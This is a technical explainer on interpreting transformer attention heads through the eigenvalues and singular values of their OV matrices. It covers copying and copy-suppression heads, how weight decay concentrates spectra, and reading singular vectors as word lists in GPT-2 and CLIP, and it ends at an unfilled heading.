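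Random matrices have eigenvalues spread evenly around zero, and Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in their models before training. After training, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model had mostly positive eigenvalues. Reading the largest entries of the heads' matrices by hand led to the same conclusion. Olsson and colleagues later found that, in small attention-only models, the score correlates well with a measure of copying based on what heads do when the model runs on text. In such models, M captures a head's whole direct effect on the logits. MLPs complicate the path from a token to a head, so the two measures may not agree as well in larger models.

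A 50,000 by 50,000 matrix looks too large for this calculation. *ReDeEP* (2024), which looks for hallucinations in systems that answer from retrieved documents, replaces the eigenvalues with an estimate based on the trace for this reason. The trace is the top half of the score, but its sign doesn't show which kind of eigenvalue is more numerous: the eigenvalues 5, −1 and −1 have a positive trace. Elhage and colleagues avoid most of the cost without an estimate. The products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so one can reorder M as

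W_V W_E W_U W_O

which is only 64 by 64 for a head of GPT-2 small's size.

Singular values don't have this property. Elhage and colleagues discovered this through a bug in their own software, which applied the same reordering to a quantity that depends on singular values. When they corrected the resulting diagram of how heads in different layers connect, it showed connections that the original had missed. The weekday head's singular values are all 1, but its eigenvalues are seven points evenly spaced around a circle in the complex plane, and they add up to zero. A perfect copier of the seven days has seven eigenvalues equal to 1.

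One of the weekday head's eigenvalues is 1, and the corresponding eigenvector weights all seven days equally. In that limited sense, the head copies the category "day of the week" while changing the particular day. The overall score is 0, so it does not reflect this copying of the category.

### When the score is wrong

Elhage and colleagues describe a matrix with only positive eigenvalues as "copying on average", and warn that it can still make some tokens lower their own logits. For example, suppose a model has two tokens and M has first row (−1, −2) and second row (3, 4). The diagonal entries add up to 3 and the determinant is 2, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 2, and the score is 1, its maximum. But the first column is (−1, 3), so attending to token 1 lowers token 1's logit by 1 and raises token 2's by 3.

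The reason is that the eigenvectors are nearly parallel. They point along (1, −1) and (2, −3), about 11 degrees apart. To represent token 1, the vector (1, 0), one has to take a large amount of the first and subtract the second:

(1, 0) = 3 · (1, −1) − (2, −3)

The matrix leaves the first eigenvector unchanged and doubles the other. The result is 3 · (1, −1) − 2 · (2, −3) = (−1, 3). Each piece keeps its direction because its eigenvalue is positive, but the pieces no longer cancel in the same way. Singular directions can't cancel like this because they are always at right angles to one another.

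The singular values of this matrix are about 5.46 and 0.37, so its spectrum is also very concentrated, with a stable rank of 1.004. The matrix passes the eigenvalue test and fits the rule of thumb for a simple operation, but it does the opposite of copying for half its tokens. The average cosine of only 0.51 is a warning sign. If it were 1, every component would have matching read and write directions, and no diagonal entry could be negative, because each would be a sum of squares with positive weights.

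The table gives the results for all the examples so far.

| Matrix | Nonzero singular values | Trace | Eigenvalue score | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Suppressing | 1, 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Relabelling | 1, 1 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Seven-day cycle | seven ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) | 5.46, 0.37 | 3 | 1 | 0.51 |

The relabelling matrix has no score because all its eigenvalues are zero, although two of its singular values are not.

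Concentration can also distort the eigenvalue score. A matrix with a single component σ u vᵀ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, σ (u · v). Its score is therefore 1 whenever u · v is positive, even if u · v is only 0.01 and the head writes almost nothing along the direction it reads. Half of all random matrices with one component would score 1, but a random head with 64 components usually scores within a few hundredths of zero. A trained head never has exactly one component, but a study that found high eigenvalue scores among its most concentrated heads would have to rule out this effect before concluding that copying and concentration are correlated.

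### Testing tokens one at a time

The diagonal of M gives a more direct test. Each diagonal entry is the amount by which attending to a token changes that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues found that these entries were mostly positive in their copying heads. They note that this test is closely related to the eigenvalue test, because the diagonal entries and the eigenvalues have the same sum. The diagonal also shows which tokens are exceptions. In the two-token example it is (−1, 4), so attending to token 1 lowers that token's logit.

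A positive diagonal isn't enough to show copying either. Suppose a head adds 1 to every logit, whichever token it attends to. Every diagonal entry is 1, and so is the eigenvalue score, but the model's probabilities don't change. Subtracting the average unembedding vector beforehand removes this problem. A head that always raises the logits of the same few common words is harder to rule out, because it has some positive diagonal entries and a positive trace without copying anything. Ruling it out requires comparing each diagonal entry with the rest of its column, to see whether a token raises its own logit more than the others.

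Wang and colleagues' copy score makes this comparison for names. It simulates a head that attends only to the name and checks whether the name is among the top five output tokens. A random OV matrix would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. The average head scores just under 20%, far above chance, though a few heads that copy strongly may account for much of that average.

The copy score is less likely to mislead than the eigenvalue score, but it is also narrower. A score above 95% for the name movers shows that they copy names, but not how they treat verbs or punctuation. The score also doesn't measure strength. It depends only on the order of the logits, so a head with tiny weights could get 100%. Finally, it assumes that the head attends to the right token. Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on 500 IOI sentences and found that the more a name mover attended to a name, the more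 it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) gives an example of an OV matrix that copies well but isn't enough for the task. Adhikari trained tiny models on a symbolic version of indirect object identification with six names. In a one-head model, the OV matrix made each name raise its own logit and slightly lower the others, which is close to ideal copying. But the head attended about equally to both names in the prompt, so the model gave each a probability of about 0.5.

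With two heads, the model solved the task perfectly. One head had the eigenvalues of a copying head and promoted both names. Half of the other head's eigenvalues were real and positive, and half were complex with negative real parts. Its output mostly pointed from the wrong name towards the right one, though it also had some component along the sum of the two names. Adding the two heads' outputs roughly cancelled the wrong name. So the head that distinguished the names had the less convincing copying score.

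### Copying with the sign reversed

The best-studied real suppressing matrix belongs to head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. This head is one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, but McDougall and colleagues showed that it does much the same thing on ordinary text, and they called this behavior copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes the model more likely to predict "war".

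The head's OV matrix suppresses most tokens in the vocabulary when the head attends to them. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most, compared with about 0.02% by chance. The result also held on real text. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

Many of the tokens that the head doesn't suppress are function words such as "of", "that" and "their". In 42% of the cases on real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as the singular of an attended plural or the same word with a capital letter. The head reverses copying for groups of related tokens as well as for single tokens.

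To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from tokens that the model was already predicting strongly, and only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. With both restrictions, the head reproduced 76.9% of its original direct effect on the model's predictions. With only the second, it reproduced 81.1%. This measure is somewhat generous, because similar restrictions preserved more than half the effect of many other late heads, though none scored as high as head 10.7. Measured by the absolute change in loss on each token, the head with both restrictions recovered only 45%.

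Singular values alone cannot distinguish a copying head from a copy-suppressing one. GPT-2 small has both kinds in layer 10, where head 10.0 is a name mover and head 10.7 suppresses copying. Reversing the sign of 10.7's OV matrix would make the head copy most of the tokens it now suppresses. The trace, eigenvalue score and average cosine would all change sign, but the singular values and every measure of their concentration would stay the same.

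Even the sign of an OV matrix's eigenvalues doesn't determine a head's function without its attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads with large negative OV eigenvalues that attend mostly to the current token. They suggest that these heads may delete information from the residual stream to free up space. Heads that discourage repetition also write the negative of what they read, so the sign alone can't distinguish the two functions.

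A head's effect on one task can also be misleading. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested heads 10.7 and 11.10 on prompts that state a falsehood, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then ask for the fact. Multiplying the two heads' attention to the false answer by 5 increased the number of correct answers from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000. When the prompt stated the correct answer instead, the same change made the model less likely to repeat it. The model then answered correctly less than 90% of the time at a factor of 5, and less than 70% at a factor of 10. The heads discourage repetition whether the repeated word is true or false, as one would expect from their OV matrices. The first result alone might have suggested that they recall facts or recognise falsehoods.

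### How many components copying needs

Singular values can't show that a head copies, but they can show limits on what it could copy. If a head's OV matrix has only one singular component, the head reads a single number from each token it attends to, the amount of that token's vector along the read direction. It then writes along one fixed direction in proportion to that number. Its outputs for different tokens differ only in this amount, so it has very little capacity to distinguish 50,000 tokens.

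A rough estimate of the number of components needed is possible under simple assumptions. Suppose each token has a vector of independent random coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the model uses the same vector to represent the token and to compute its logit. The OV matrix has k equally strong components whose read and write directions match, so it keeps k dimensions of the input and discards the rest. The head attends to one token only, and no other part of the model affects the logits. Then:

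1. The attended token's own logit is a sum of k squares, which is about k.
2. The logit of any other token is a sum of k products that are as likely to be negative as positive. It is 0 on average, with a typical size of √k.
3. The highest of N such logits is about √k · √(2 ln N), from the standard approximation for the largest of N normally distributed numbers.
4. The attended token wins if k is greater than √k · √(2 ln N), which means k > 2 ln N.

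For 50,000 rival tokens, 2 ln N is 21.6, so the head needs about 22 components, a third of the 64 available in GPT-2 small. A vocabulary five times larger would require only about three more. Under the same assumptions, a token scores higher than all its rivals about 70% of the time with 22 components and about 95% with 31, so the threshold isn't sharp. A typical token needs only about 14 components to reach the top five, as the copy score requires.

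This result reverses the rule of thumb for exact copying. The matrix that best copies whatever token the head attends to is the identity, whose singular values are all equal, even though copying is a simple operation to describe. A head that copies tokens one by one should therefore have many components of comparable strength. If one or two components dominated and the rest were close to zero, that would be a reason to doubt that the head can copy this way.

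A long tail changes the picture. With unequal singular values, the same argument replaces k with

(Σ σ_i)² / Σ σ_i²

The ratio in the formula has the same form as the participation ratio, but with singular values in place of their squares. The earlier spectrum, with one value of 10 followed by 63 ones, looks very concentrated by stable rank and participation ratio. But its ratio in the formula is 32.7, well above 22, because the weak components together carry enough information to identify the token. A spectrum of four equal values looks less concentrated by both measures, but its ratio is only 4. The evidence against token copying is therefore that the smaller singular values are too weak, which a measure dominated by the largest one can miss.

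A head that falls well short of the threshold can still copy a coarser attribute, such as grammatical number. Suppose it has one strong component whose read and write directions both separate singular words from plural ones. Attending to "dogs" would then raise the logits of plural words in general and lower those of singular words. Elhage and colleagues report similar heads in models slightly larger than their main examples, where the heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model predict the right pronouns and verb forms. Elhage and colleagues regard this as copying in a meaningful sense, although the heads don't exactly copy individual tokens. A head could also copy an attribute through some of its components and do unrelated work through the rest.

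Copying could take fewer than 22 dimensions, because that estimate assumes random token vectors and real ones aren't random. In principle, two dimensions are enough for any vocabulary. If 50,000 token vectors of equal length are spaced evenly around a circle, each has a larger dot product with itself than with any other. But the copied token's logit would be higher than the next by only about eight parts in a billion, so the head's output would have to be enormous to affect which token the model predicts.

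Real embeddings depart from these assumptions in ways that can raise or lower the number of components a head needs for copying. Related words such as "prison" and "prisons" have similar vectors, so a head needs more components to separate them than it would for random vectors. Elhage and colleagues also found that token embeddings in their wider models are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. Components that read from outside that fraction contribute little to copying, however large their singular values are.

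However, a head rarely has to raise the copied token's score above the whole vocabulary by itself. In an IOI sentence, the grammar makes a name likely, and the rest of the model can rule out most other words. If 100 plausible names remain, the formula gives about nine components. A single component is enough to rank the correct name above one random alternative, such as Mary above John, three times out of four. A name mover that only has to copy names could therefore have a more concentrated spectrum than a head that copies arbitrary tokens. The estimate of 22 or more components should apply more closely to an induction head that can repeat random strings, because the context doesn't narrow down the candidates.

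## Measured spectra of trained heads, and why training concentrates them

In 2022 two researchers plotted the singular values of one head's OV matrix in GPT-2 medium, which is larger than GPT-2 small and has 24 layers of 16 heads. Each head has an internal size of 64, as in GPT-2 small, so at most 64 singular values can be nonzero. On a logarithmic scale, the first few values fall steeply and the rest follow a nearly straight line down to the 64th, so each of these is smaller than the one before by about the same percentage. The researchers called this decline slow and took it as some evidence that the head uses most of the space available to it.

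### A disputed plot

The first version of the plot ran past the 64th value, into numbers that are zero apart from rounding error. A logarithmic axis gives such tiny numbers a lot of room, so the 64 real values looked almost level. One commenter concluded that nearly all the values were either about 10 or about 0. If so, the head would pass on 64 dimensions equally and discard the rest, and its individual components would mean little, because equal singular values leave their directions undetermined. Another commenter saw a bend at the start of the curve and suspected the first values were far larger than the rest. He thought a linear scale would show this better, but he wasn't confident.

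The researchers then cut the plot off at 64. The new plot confirms that the spectrum falls steeply at first and rules out reading it as level. They kept the logarithmic scale, reasoning that spectra usually follow exponentials or power laws.

Very different spectra can look like straight lines on a logarithmic plot, so changing the scale doesn't show how much of its space the head uses. The table gives three measures for two exponential spectra of 64 values, and its last row gives approximate figures for the product of two random matrices the size of a GPT-2 medium head's factors.

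| Spectrum | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 10-fold fall from first to last | 52.4 | 26.9 | 14.1 |
| Exponential, 100-fold fall from first to last | 35.3 | 13.7 | 7.4 |
| Random product | 63 | 57 | 34 |

When the singular values fall 10-fold, the head uses most of its space by effective rank but less than a quarter of it by stable rank. Both exponential spectra are clearly more concentrated than the random product. So the researchers and the commenter who suspected large early values could both be right about the same head.

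The steep start may also have little to do with this head, since the strongest component of an OV matrix in GPT-2 medium usually just separates common tokens from rare ones. The plot covers only one of the model's 384 heads, so it can't show whether copying heads are more concentrated than others.

### Separate factors in GPT-2 small

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* covers all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but it gives the effective ranks of the value and output matrices separately. These ranks are on average fairly close to the maximum of 64, though some heads have noticeably lower ones, especially in their output matrices.

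These figures don't determine the effective rank of the OV matrix. A model can store the same head with different factors, and the product also depends on how the factors line up inside the head. Suppose W_V and W_O both have the singular values 3 and 1, which gives each an effective rank of 1.75. If the strong internal direction of W_V feeds the strong direction of W_O, the product has singular values 9 and 1 and an effective rank of 1.38. If it feeds the weak direction, both singular values are 3 and the effective rank is 2. Two heads with identical figures for their factors can therefore have OV matrices with different effective ranks, one lower than those of the factors and one higher.

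The same paper's more useful result about singular values comes from a measure that ignores them, the projection kernel. This measures the overlap between the set of directions that one head writes to and the set that a later head reads from. It is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets, so in GPT-2 small it ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 64 (identical sets).

Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the projection kernel mostly agrees with the composition score, which gives more weight to directions with large singular values. Their rank correlations are between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three kinds of connection. Among the pairs in the top 3% of either score, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. The projection kernel's highest scores include known connections, such as the one from inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6. The composition score's top pairs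 involve 46 heads, 30 of which have no known role in the paper's classification. In a two-layer model with no MLPs, the projection kernel identified the links from both previous-token heads to the main induction head, while the composition score was high for only one of them.

In this case, ignoring the sizes of the singular values made the known circuit easier to see, which counts against treating the largest ones as the most important. But this concerns connections between heads, so it doesn't test whether a concentrated OV matrix has a simple function.

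### A missing measurement

No one appears to have published effective ranks for the OV matrices of individual heads in a current model, or a correlation between those ranks and copying scores. The rule of thumb that a concentrated spectrum marks a simple operation such as copying has therefore not been tested directly. For GPT-2 small, the test would need only 144 decompositions of 64 by 64 matrices and a copying score for each head.

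The closest large survey is of QK matrices. Lee computed their spectra for every head in five models and found that the median head needs between 38 components (Llama 3.2 1B, with 64-dimensional heads) and 75 (Llama 3.2 3B, with 128-dimensional heads) to reach 90% of the sum of squared singular values. Lee calls these spectra flat, which is fair in that no single component dominates. In GPT-2 the strongest component holds 5% of the total, compared with about 3% for a random product of the same size. But the top ten hold 33%, about twice their share if all 64 were equal.

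One can't assume that OV matrices look like QK matrices. The two have different functions, and where researchers have measured both in the same model, training has affected them differently.

### Weight statistics that do track head type

Some numbers computed from a head's weights alone are related to what the head does. The clearest examples come from QK matrices, and none of them measures how concentrated the singular values are.

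*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) splits each QK matrix of GPT-2 small into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. When the attending and attended vectors swap places, the symmetric part of the attention score stays the same and the antisymmetric part changes sign. Across the 144 heads, Li correlated the size of the antisymmetric part and two eigenvalue-based measures with scores for four kinds of behaviour. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, and a duplicate-token head attends to an earlier copy of the current token.

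| QK measure | Previous token | Duplicate token | Induction | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric share | +0.47 | −0.59 | −0.50 | 0.06, not significant |
| Positive share of eigenvalues | −0.63 | +0.59 | +0.57 | not significant |
| Size of imaginary parts | +0.56 | −0.65 | −0.61 | not significant |

The columns for attention behaviour make sense, because finding a copy of the current token depends on similarity, which is symmetric, while attending one step back requires a direction. Induction heads were also on the symmetric side, although Li had predicted the opposite before running the test. Li's explanation is that a previous-token head has already written the identity of the preceding token into the residual stream, so the induction head only has to match the current token to that identity.

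Copying was unrelated to all three measures. Li uses it as a control because it depends on the OV matrix, so there is no reason to expect the QK matrix to predict it. The result therefore leaves open whether the OV spectrum is related to copying, but it shows that a statistic can separate several types of head and still contain no information about whether a head copies.

As a baseline for each head, Li built random matrices with the same singular values but random read and write directions. On at least one of two measures, 141 of the 144 heads differed clearly from their baseline. Since the singular values were identical, the difference had to come from how the read and write directions relate to each other, which also determines whether an OV matrix copies, suppresses or relabels.

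Even these correlations are a limited guide to function. None of the spectral measures predicted which heads would matter when Li removed the antisymmetric part from one head at a time. Removing it from head 5.1 raised the model's loss on an induction task from 0.21 to 1.77, and the next-largest effect was about 15 times smaller.

The meaning of a statistic can also depend on the architecture. Li compared seven models by the imaginary share of the eigenvalues of each head's QK matrix, which measures how much the matrix rotates its input. The strongest previous-token heads typically ranked between the 79th and 89th percentiles of their model in the three models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, and between the 14th and 26th in the four that handle position in other ways. Seven models is a small sample, but applying the GPT-2 pattern to Llama would have meant looking for previous-token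 heads among those with low imaginary shares, when the strongest ones had high shares.

Bento's statistic applies only to models with such rotations. It compares the QK matrix for two tokens at the same position with the matrix for tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and more positions apart, and averages the squared size of the change relative to the original. A value of zero means that distance does not affect the attention score at any of those separations. The statistic's negative correlation with induction scores fits Li's findings, because an induction head has to find matching content wherever it occurs.

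Bento describes the number as a capacity. A head with a low value can't make much use of distance, but a high value doesn't mean that the head uses it. The spectrum of an OV matrix measures capacity in the same sense.

### Why weight decay favours a few strong components

A head's spectrum can become concentrated for a reason that has nothing to do with its function. Most language models train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small percentage at each step. For ordinary gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty to the loss. For one head's value and output matrices the penalty is

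(λ/2)(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²)

where λ sets its strength and ‖W‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Its square root, ‖W‖, is the Frobenius norm. The sum of squared entries also equals the sum of squared singular values, so weight decay looks as if it should shrink the whole spectrum evenly. It doesn't, because it acts on the two factors and not on their product.

The derivation takes four steps:

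1. By the definition of singular directions, σ_i = u_iᵀ W_O W_V v_i. This is the dot product of two short vectors, a_i = W_Oᵀ u_i and b_i = W_V v_i.
2. For any two vectors, a · b is at most ½(|a|² + |b|²), because |a − b|² can't be negative.
3. Adding this up over all components gives Σ σ_i ≤ ½(Σ |a_i|² + Σ |b_i|²).
4. The write directions u_i are perpendicular and have length one, so Σ |a_i|² can't exceed ‖W_O‖². In the same way, Σ |b_i|² can't exceed ‖W_V‖².

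The result is

Σ σ_i ≤ ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²)

The two sides are equal when each factor contributes √σ_i to each singular value σ_i. The smallest possible penalty for a given OV matrix is therefore λ Σ σ_i, where the sum of singular values is called the nuclear norm.

A head with the spectrum (2, 0, 0, 0) and one with (1, 1, 1, 1) have OV matrices with the same Frobenius norm, because the squared singular values add up to 4 in both cases. On random inputs, their outputs also have the same average squared length. If the model stored each OV matrix whole, the weight decay penalty would be 2λ for both heads. With two factors, the penalty is 2λ for the concentrated head and 4λ for the flat one. The gap grows with the number of components. The penalty for 64 equal singular values is eight times that for a single one with the same Frobenius norm.

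In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) work out how weight decay changes the spectrum of a simple linear model with two factors, a squared-error loss and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Weight decay of strength λ subtracts λ from each singular value that the product would otherwise learn, and any value below λ becomes zero. If the model used a single matrix instead, weight decay would divide all the singular values by 1 + λ and leave the concentration unchanged.

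For example, suppose the targets are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, with an effective rank of 4.4. If λ is 0.3, the factored model learns 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the effective rank falls to 3.4. A second head with targets half as large learns 0.2 and 0.1 and loses the other three components, for an effective rank of 1.9. Its targets are in the same proportions as the first head's, but fitting them reduces the loss by less. A real head isn't a linear model of this kind, but the example shows how a head could look simpler than another only because it is less useful.

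The penalty can take effect well before training ends. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that under idealised gradient descent with very small steps, the difference between W_OᵀW_O and W_V W_Vᵀ shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by λ. The task loss depends only on the product of the factors, so its gradient changes both terms by the same amount, and only weight decay affects their difference. When the difference is zero, each factor has singular values √σ_i and the penalty equals λ Σ σ_i.

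If a head's factors were balanced, the singular values of W_V and W_O would both be the square roots of the OV matrix's. The two factors would then have the same effective rank, which would be higher than the product's unless the spectrum is perfectly flat. Some heads in GPT-2 small have output matrices with a noticeably lower effective rank than their value matrices, so those heads can't be exactly balanced.

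### Experiments with weight decay

Real models usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient separately and applies the decay directly to the weights. The exact proof doesn't cover AdamW, so Kobayashi and colleagues tested the effect experimentally. They varied the decay on the attention layers, kept it fixed elsewhere, and measured threshold rank, the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of the sum.

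The smallest test used a two-layer attention-only model that had to memorise 20 pairs of tokens from its prompt and recall the partner of one of them. More weight decay lowered the rank of the first layer's OV matrices and made the two factors become balanced faster. More decay also lowered the rank in a 125-million-parameter language model and in a Vision Transformer, which classifies images. A decay of 0.1, the value used for GPT-3 and Llama 2, noticeably lowered the rank compared with no decay.

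The language model's performance changed much less. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. With the MLP decay at 0.1, perplexity was 11.72 with no decay on the attention layers, 11.67 with a decay of 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25. The experiment didn't measure what individual heads did, so some may have changed function. Still, changing one training setting can clearly alter a model's attention spectra while barely affecting how well it predicts text.

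Kobayashi and colleagues also examined the trained weights of Llama 2 7B. The factors were close to balanced, and the sum of singular values almost matched its upper bound in nearly every head. This suggests that weight decay penalized that sum during training. The result doesn't show that the spectra are concentrated, because balanced factors can have a product with any spectrum.

A later test found a much weaker effect on OV matrices. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with the OLMo-2 and Llama-2 architectures and applied the same 95% measure. More weight decay again lowered the rank, but at the usual setting of 0.1 both the QK and the OV matrices of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model stayed close to full rank. The matrices of the fully trained public version were also close to full rank.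 At a decay of 1.0, the rank of the QK matrices fell by about half, while the OV matrices still had nearly full rank. In the Llama-2 models, the OV rank hardly changed as decay increased to 1.0, then collapsed at the same point as performance dropped sharply.

The derivation applies equally to QK and OV matrices, so it can't explain this difference. Sharing value matrices between heads doesn't explain it either. In the Llama-2 models, eight heads share each value matrix, so the penalty falls on their combined OV matrices and not on each head's own. But the OLMo-2 model has no sharing and shows the same pattern. The weaker OV components may reduce the loss enough to outweigh the penalty. That would fit the estimate that copying arbitrary tokens takes many components, though Han and colleagues didn't test what the components do.

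"Close to full rank" can also mislead, because the 95% measure can miss a dominant component. For example, the spectrum with one value of 10 followed by 63 ones sums to 73, and reaching 95% of that takes 61 of the 64 values. A perfectly flat spectrum also takes 61, although the stable ranks of the two are 1.63 and 64, respectively. The reported figures are also averages over the heads of a layer, so a few highly concentrated heads would barely affect them. The OV matrices in these models may well have both long tails and strong first components, as the head in GPT-2 medium seems to.

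Training choices other than weight decay also matter. Han and colleagues trained another set of OLMo-2 models on seven times as much text, and at a decay of 0.1 these models' attention matrices generally had a lower rank than those of the shorter runs and the public model. The public model had trained on far more text than either set of runs, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. They suspect the learning-rate schedule, since the rate stayed constant for most of training in this set and fell gradually in the others.

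## Reading singular vectors as words

"The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable" (2022), which published the GPT-2 medium spectrum, focuses mainly on the singular vectors. It translates them into lists of words, many with an obvious theme, such as journalism or cold weather. If every component of a head had such a theme, one could describe what the head writes without running the model. A head with only a few strong components would then have a short description, which is one reason to expect a concentrated head to be simple.

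### From a direction to a list of tokens

The method, often called vocabulary projection, has three steps:

1. Decompose the OV matrix and choose a write direction u_i. In GPT-2 medium this is a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. Multiply it by the unembedding matrix. The result, W_U u_i, has one score for each of the 50,257 tokens.
3. Sort the scores and read off the highest tokens.

Ignoring the final normalisation, W_U u_i is how much each logit would change if the head wrote one unit along u_i and no later layer used it. The list is a reasonable guide to the head's direct effect at layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, where few layers remain, but after layer 2 most of the model's layers can still read and transform what the head wrote.

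The bottom of the list matters as much as the top, because the head writes along either u_i or −u_i, depending on whether the input's component along the read direction is positive or negative. Which end counts as the top is arbitrary, because the sign of u_i is.

### Themes in GPT-2 medium

Some heads had a broad topic, with a different aspect of it in each component. The table gives the researchers' own readings.

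| Head | Broad topic | Topics of individual components |
|---|---|---|
| 22.10 | Writing and media | Writing; recordings; journals and newspapers; social media |
| 22.15 | Groups and organisations | Playing; musicians, theatre and film; teams |
| 22.8 | Places | Countries and cities, but also computer operating systems |
| 19.5 | Law | Lawsuits; prisons; insurance; marriages |
| 22.3 | None | Cold; rain; hunting; killing and the undead; dogs |

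Head 22.3 is a problem for the idea that each head has one job, because its components are individually clear but mostly unrelated.

The strongest component usually had no topic. Its list ran from the most common tokens at one end to the rarest at the other. In head 22.3 the rare tokens were at the top, but this difference doesn't matter because the sign is arbitrary. If this component is much stronger than the others, the head's spectrum is concentrated for a reason unrelated to its topic. Comparisons of concentration across heads should therefore also include the measure calculated without the first component.

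In other components, the two ends sometimes had opposite meanings, such as fire and ice in one component of head 22.3. The researchers suggested that fire and ice rarely appear together, so a model can put them on the same axis with little interference. More often the two ends were different aspects of one topic, such as hearing and listening.

The lists were much less readable in early layers. Around layer 5, most had no theme the researchers could recognise, though a few were as clear as those in later layers. Lists from early layers also more often grouped words by form, such as adverbs ending in -ly, or contained fragments left over from tokenisation.

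As a control, the researchers applied the method to random Gaussian matrices and found no themes. So the unembedding doesn't produce themed lists from just any direction. But the control doesn't show that the singular vectors are the right directions within a head. A random mixture of head 22.10's write directions might also give a list about media, because most of the directions in the mixture concern media. Testing this would require comparing the singular vectors' lists with lists from random rotations of the same head's write directions.

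### Labelled MLPs, unlabelled heads

The researchers reported that about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in later layers were highly interpretable. They hand-labelled only the MLP input weights in GPT-2 medium, with 40 directions in each of 24 layers, and didn't measure interpretability for attention heads. Labelling these 960 directions took about six hours, or roughly 20 seconds each. They counted a direction as interpretable if about 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme, and they rejected lists that mixed several themes.

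The proportion of interpretable directions increased with depth. Within a layer, the first direction was usually uninterpretable, the middle ones were the easiest to interpret, and the later ones became harder. The researchers also had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2. It found themes in about 70–80% of them, with no decline from the first to the thirtieth, which the researchers called a major inconsistency with the hand labels. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and a second prompt that checked its answers only partly fixed this.

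Labeling 50 directions per head in the OV matrices of GPT-2 medium would have required 19,200 labels. The researchers estimated that this would take about 100 hours, so they looked at examples instead. They had the impression that the lists for heads often began to get worse around the thirtieth component. The examples show that some heads have readable components, but we don't know how common such components are or whether they are more common in concentrated heads.

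### How much of a vector a list captures

A list of top tokens can have a clear theme and still leave out most of the vector. When the researchers turned a singular vector's top tokens back into a vector, its cosine with the original was only about 0.5, so it accounted for about a quarter of the original's squared length. They suspected that some of the loss came from how they converted tokens into vectors.

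*From Weights to Concepts* studied this problem in CLIP. Because CLIP maps images and text into a shared vector space, one can compare an image head's write direction with the vector of any phrase, not just single tokens. The study covered the last four layers of a 24-layer CLIP model, with 16 heads per layer and 64 components per head, for a total of 4,096 components. It used ConceptNet, a collection of about 1.35 million concepts, as its dictionary.

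Suppose a direction represents a red apple and the dictionary has no entry for that. A search for the nearest concept might return "red" or "apple" and miss the combination. The study therefore built each direction from several concepts with positive weights:

1. Choose the concept closest to the direction.
2. Work out what part of the direction remains unexplained.
3. Choose another concept that is close to this remainder and also similar in meaning to the concepts already chosen.
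4. Recalculate all the weights, and repeat until the set has a fixed number of concepts, often five.

Four of the results, with the study's layer numbers, were:

- 23.8.0: shades of red, such as "scarlet reds"
- 22.7.0: winter, such as "barren trees in winter"
- 21.11.3: Californian beaches, such as "surf culture"
- 20.4.0: pairs, such as "comedy duos"

Three of these are the strongest components of their heads, and they have clear meanings, unlike the word-frequency components in GPT-2 medium. The difference may be partly due to the selection of examples and partly to the processing. Before comparing directions with concepts, the study subtracted the average image vector from the directions and the average text vector from the concepts, which may have removed a component that would otherwise dominate. The decomposition used only weights, but the interpretation also depended on data, because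 the average image vector came from a large image dataset.

The language model GPT-5-mini rated how coherent each set of concepts was, and the study measured how well the concepts reconstructed the original direction. Taking the nearest concepts gave coherent sets but poor reconstructions, and increasing the number from 5 to 50 hardly helped. A standard algorithm that only minimised the reconstruction error gave good reconstructions but incoherent sets. The new method did well on both measures, but even with 50 concepts it couldn't reconstruct every direction fully. The missing parts may not matter much for classification, since CLIP's accuracy barely changed on several datasets when the study replaced the last layer's singular vectors with their reconstructions.

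The word lists for GPT-2 come from the same nearest-match approach, so their coherence is weak evidence that they are complete. Their dictionary is also more limited, because a token is often only part of a word.

In CLIP, as in GPT-2, both coherence and reconstruction were worse in earlier layers. The study suggests that this may be because earlier layers represent simpler visual features, which a dictionary of everyday concepts doesn't describe well. It also suggests that the projection into the shared space may fit earlier layers poorly, because it is designed for the final layer's vectors and the residual stream may use different directions earlier on. This second limitation applies equally to GPT-2's unembedding, so an early head whose singular vectors are unreadable may still have a simple function.

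### Word lists and measured behaviour

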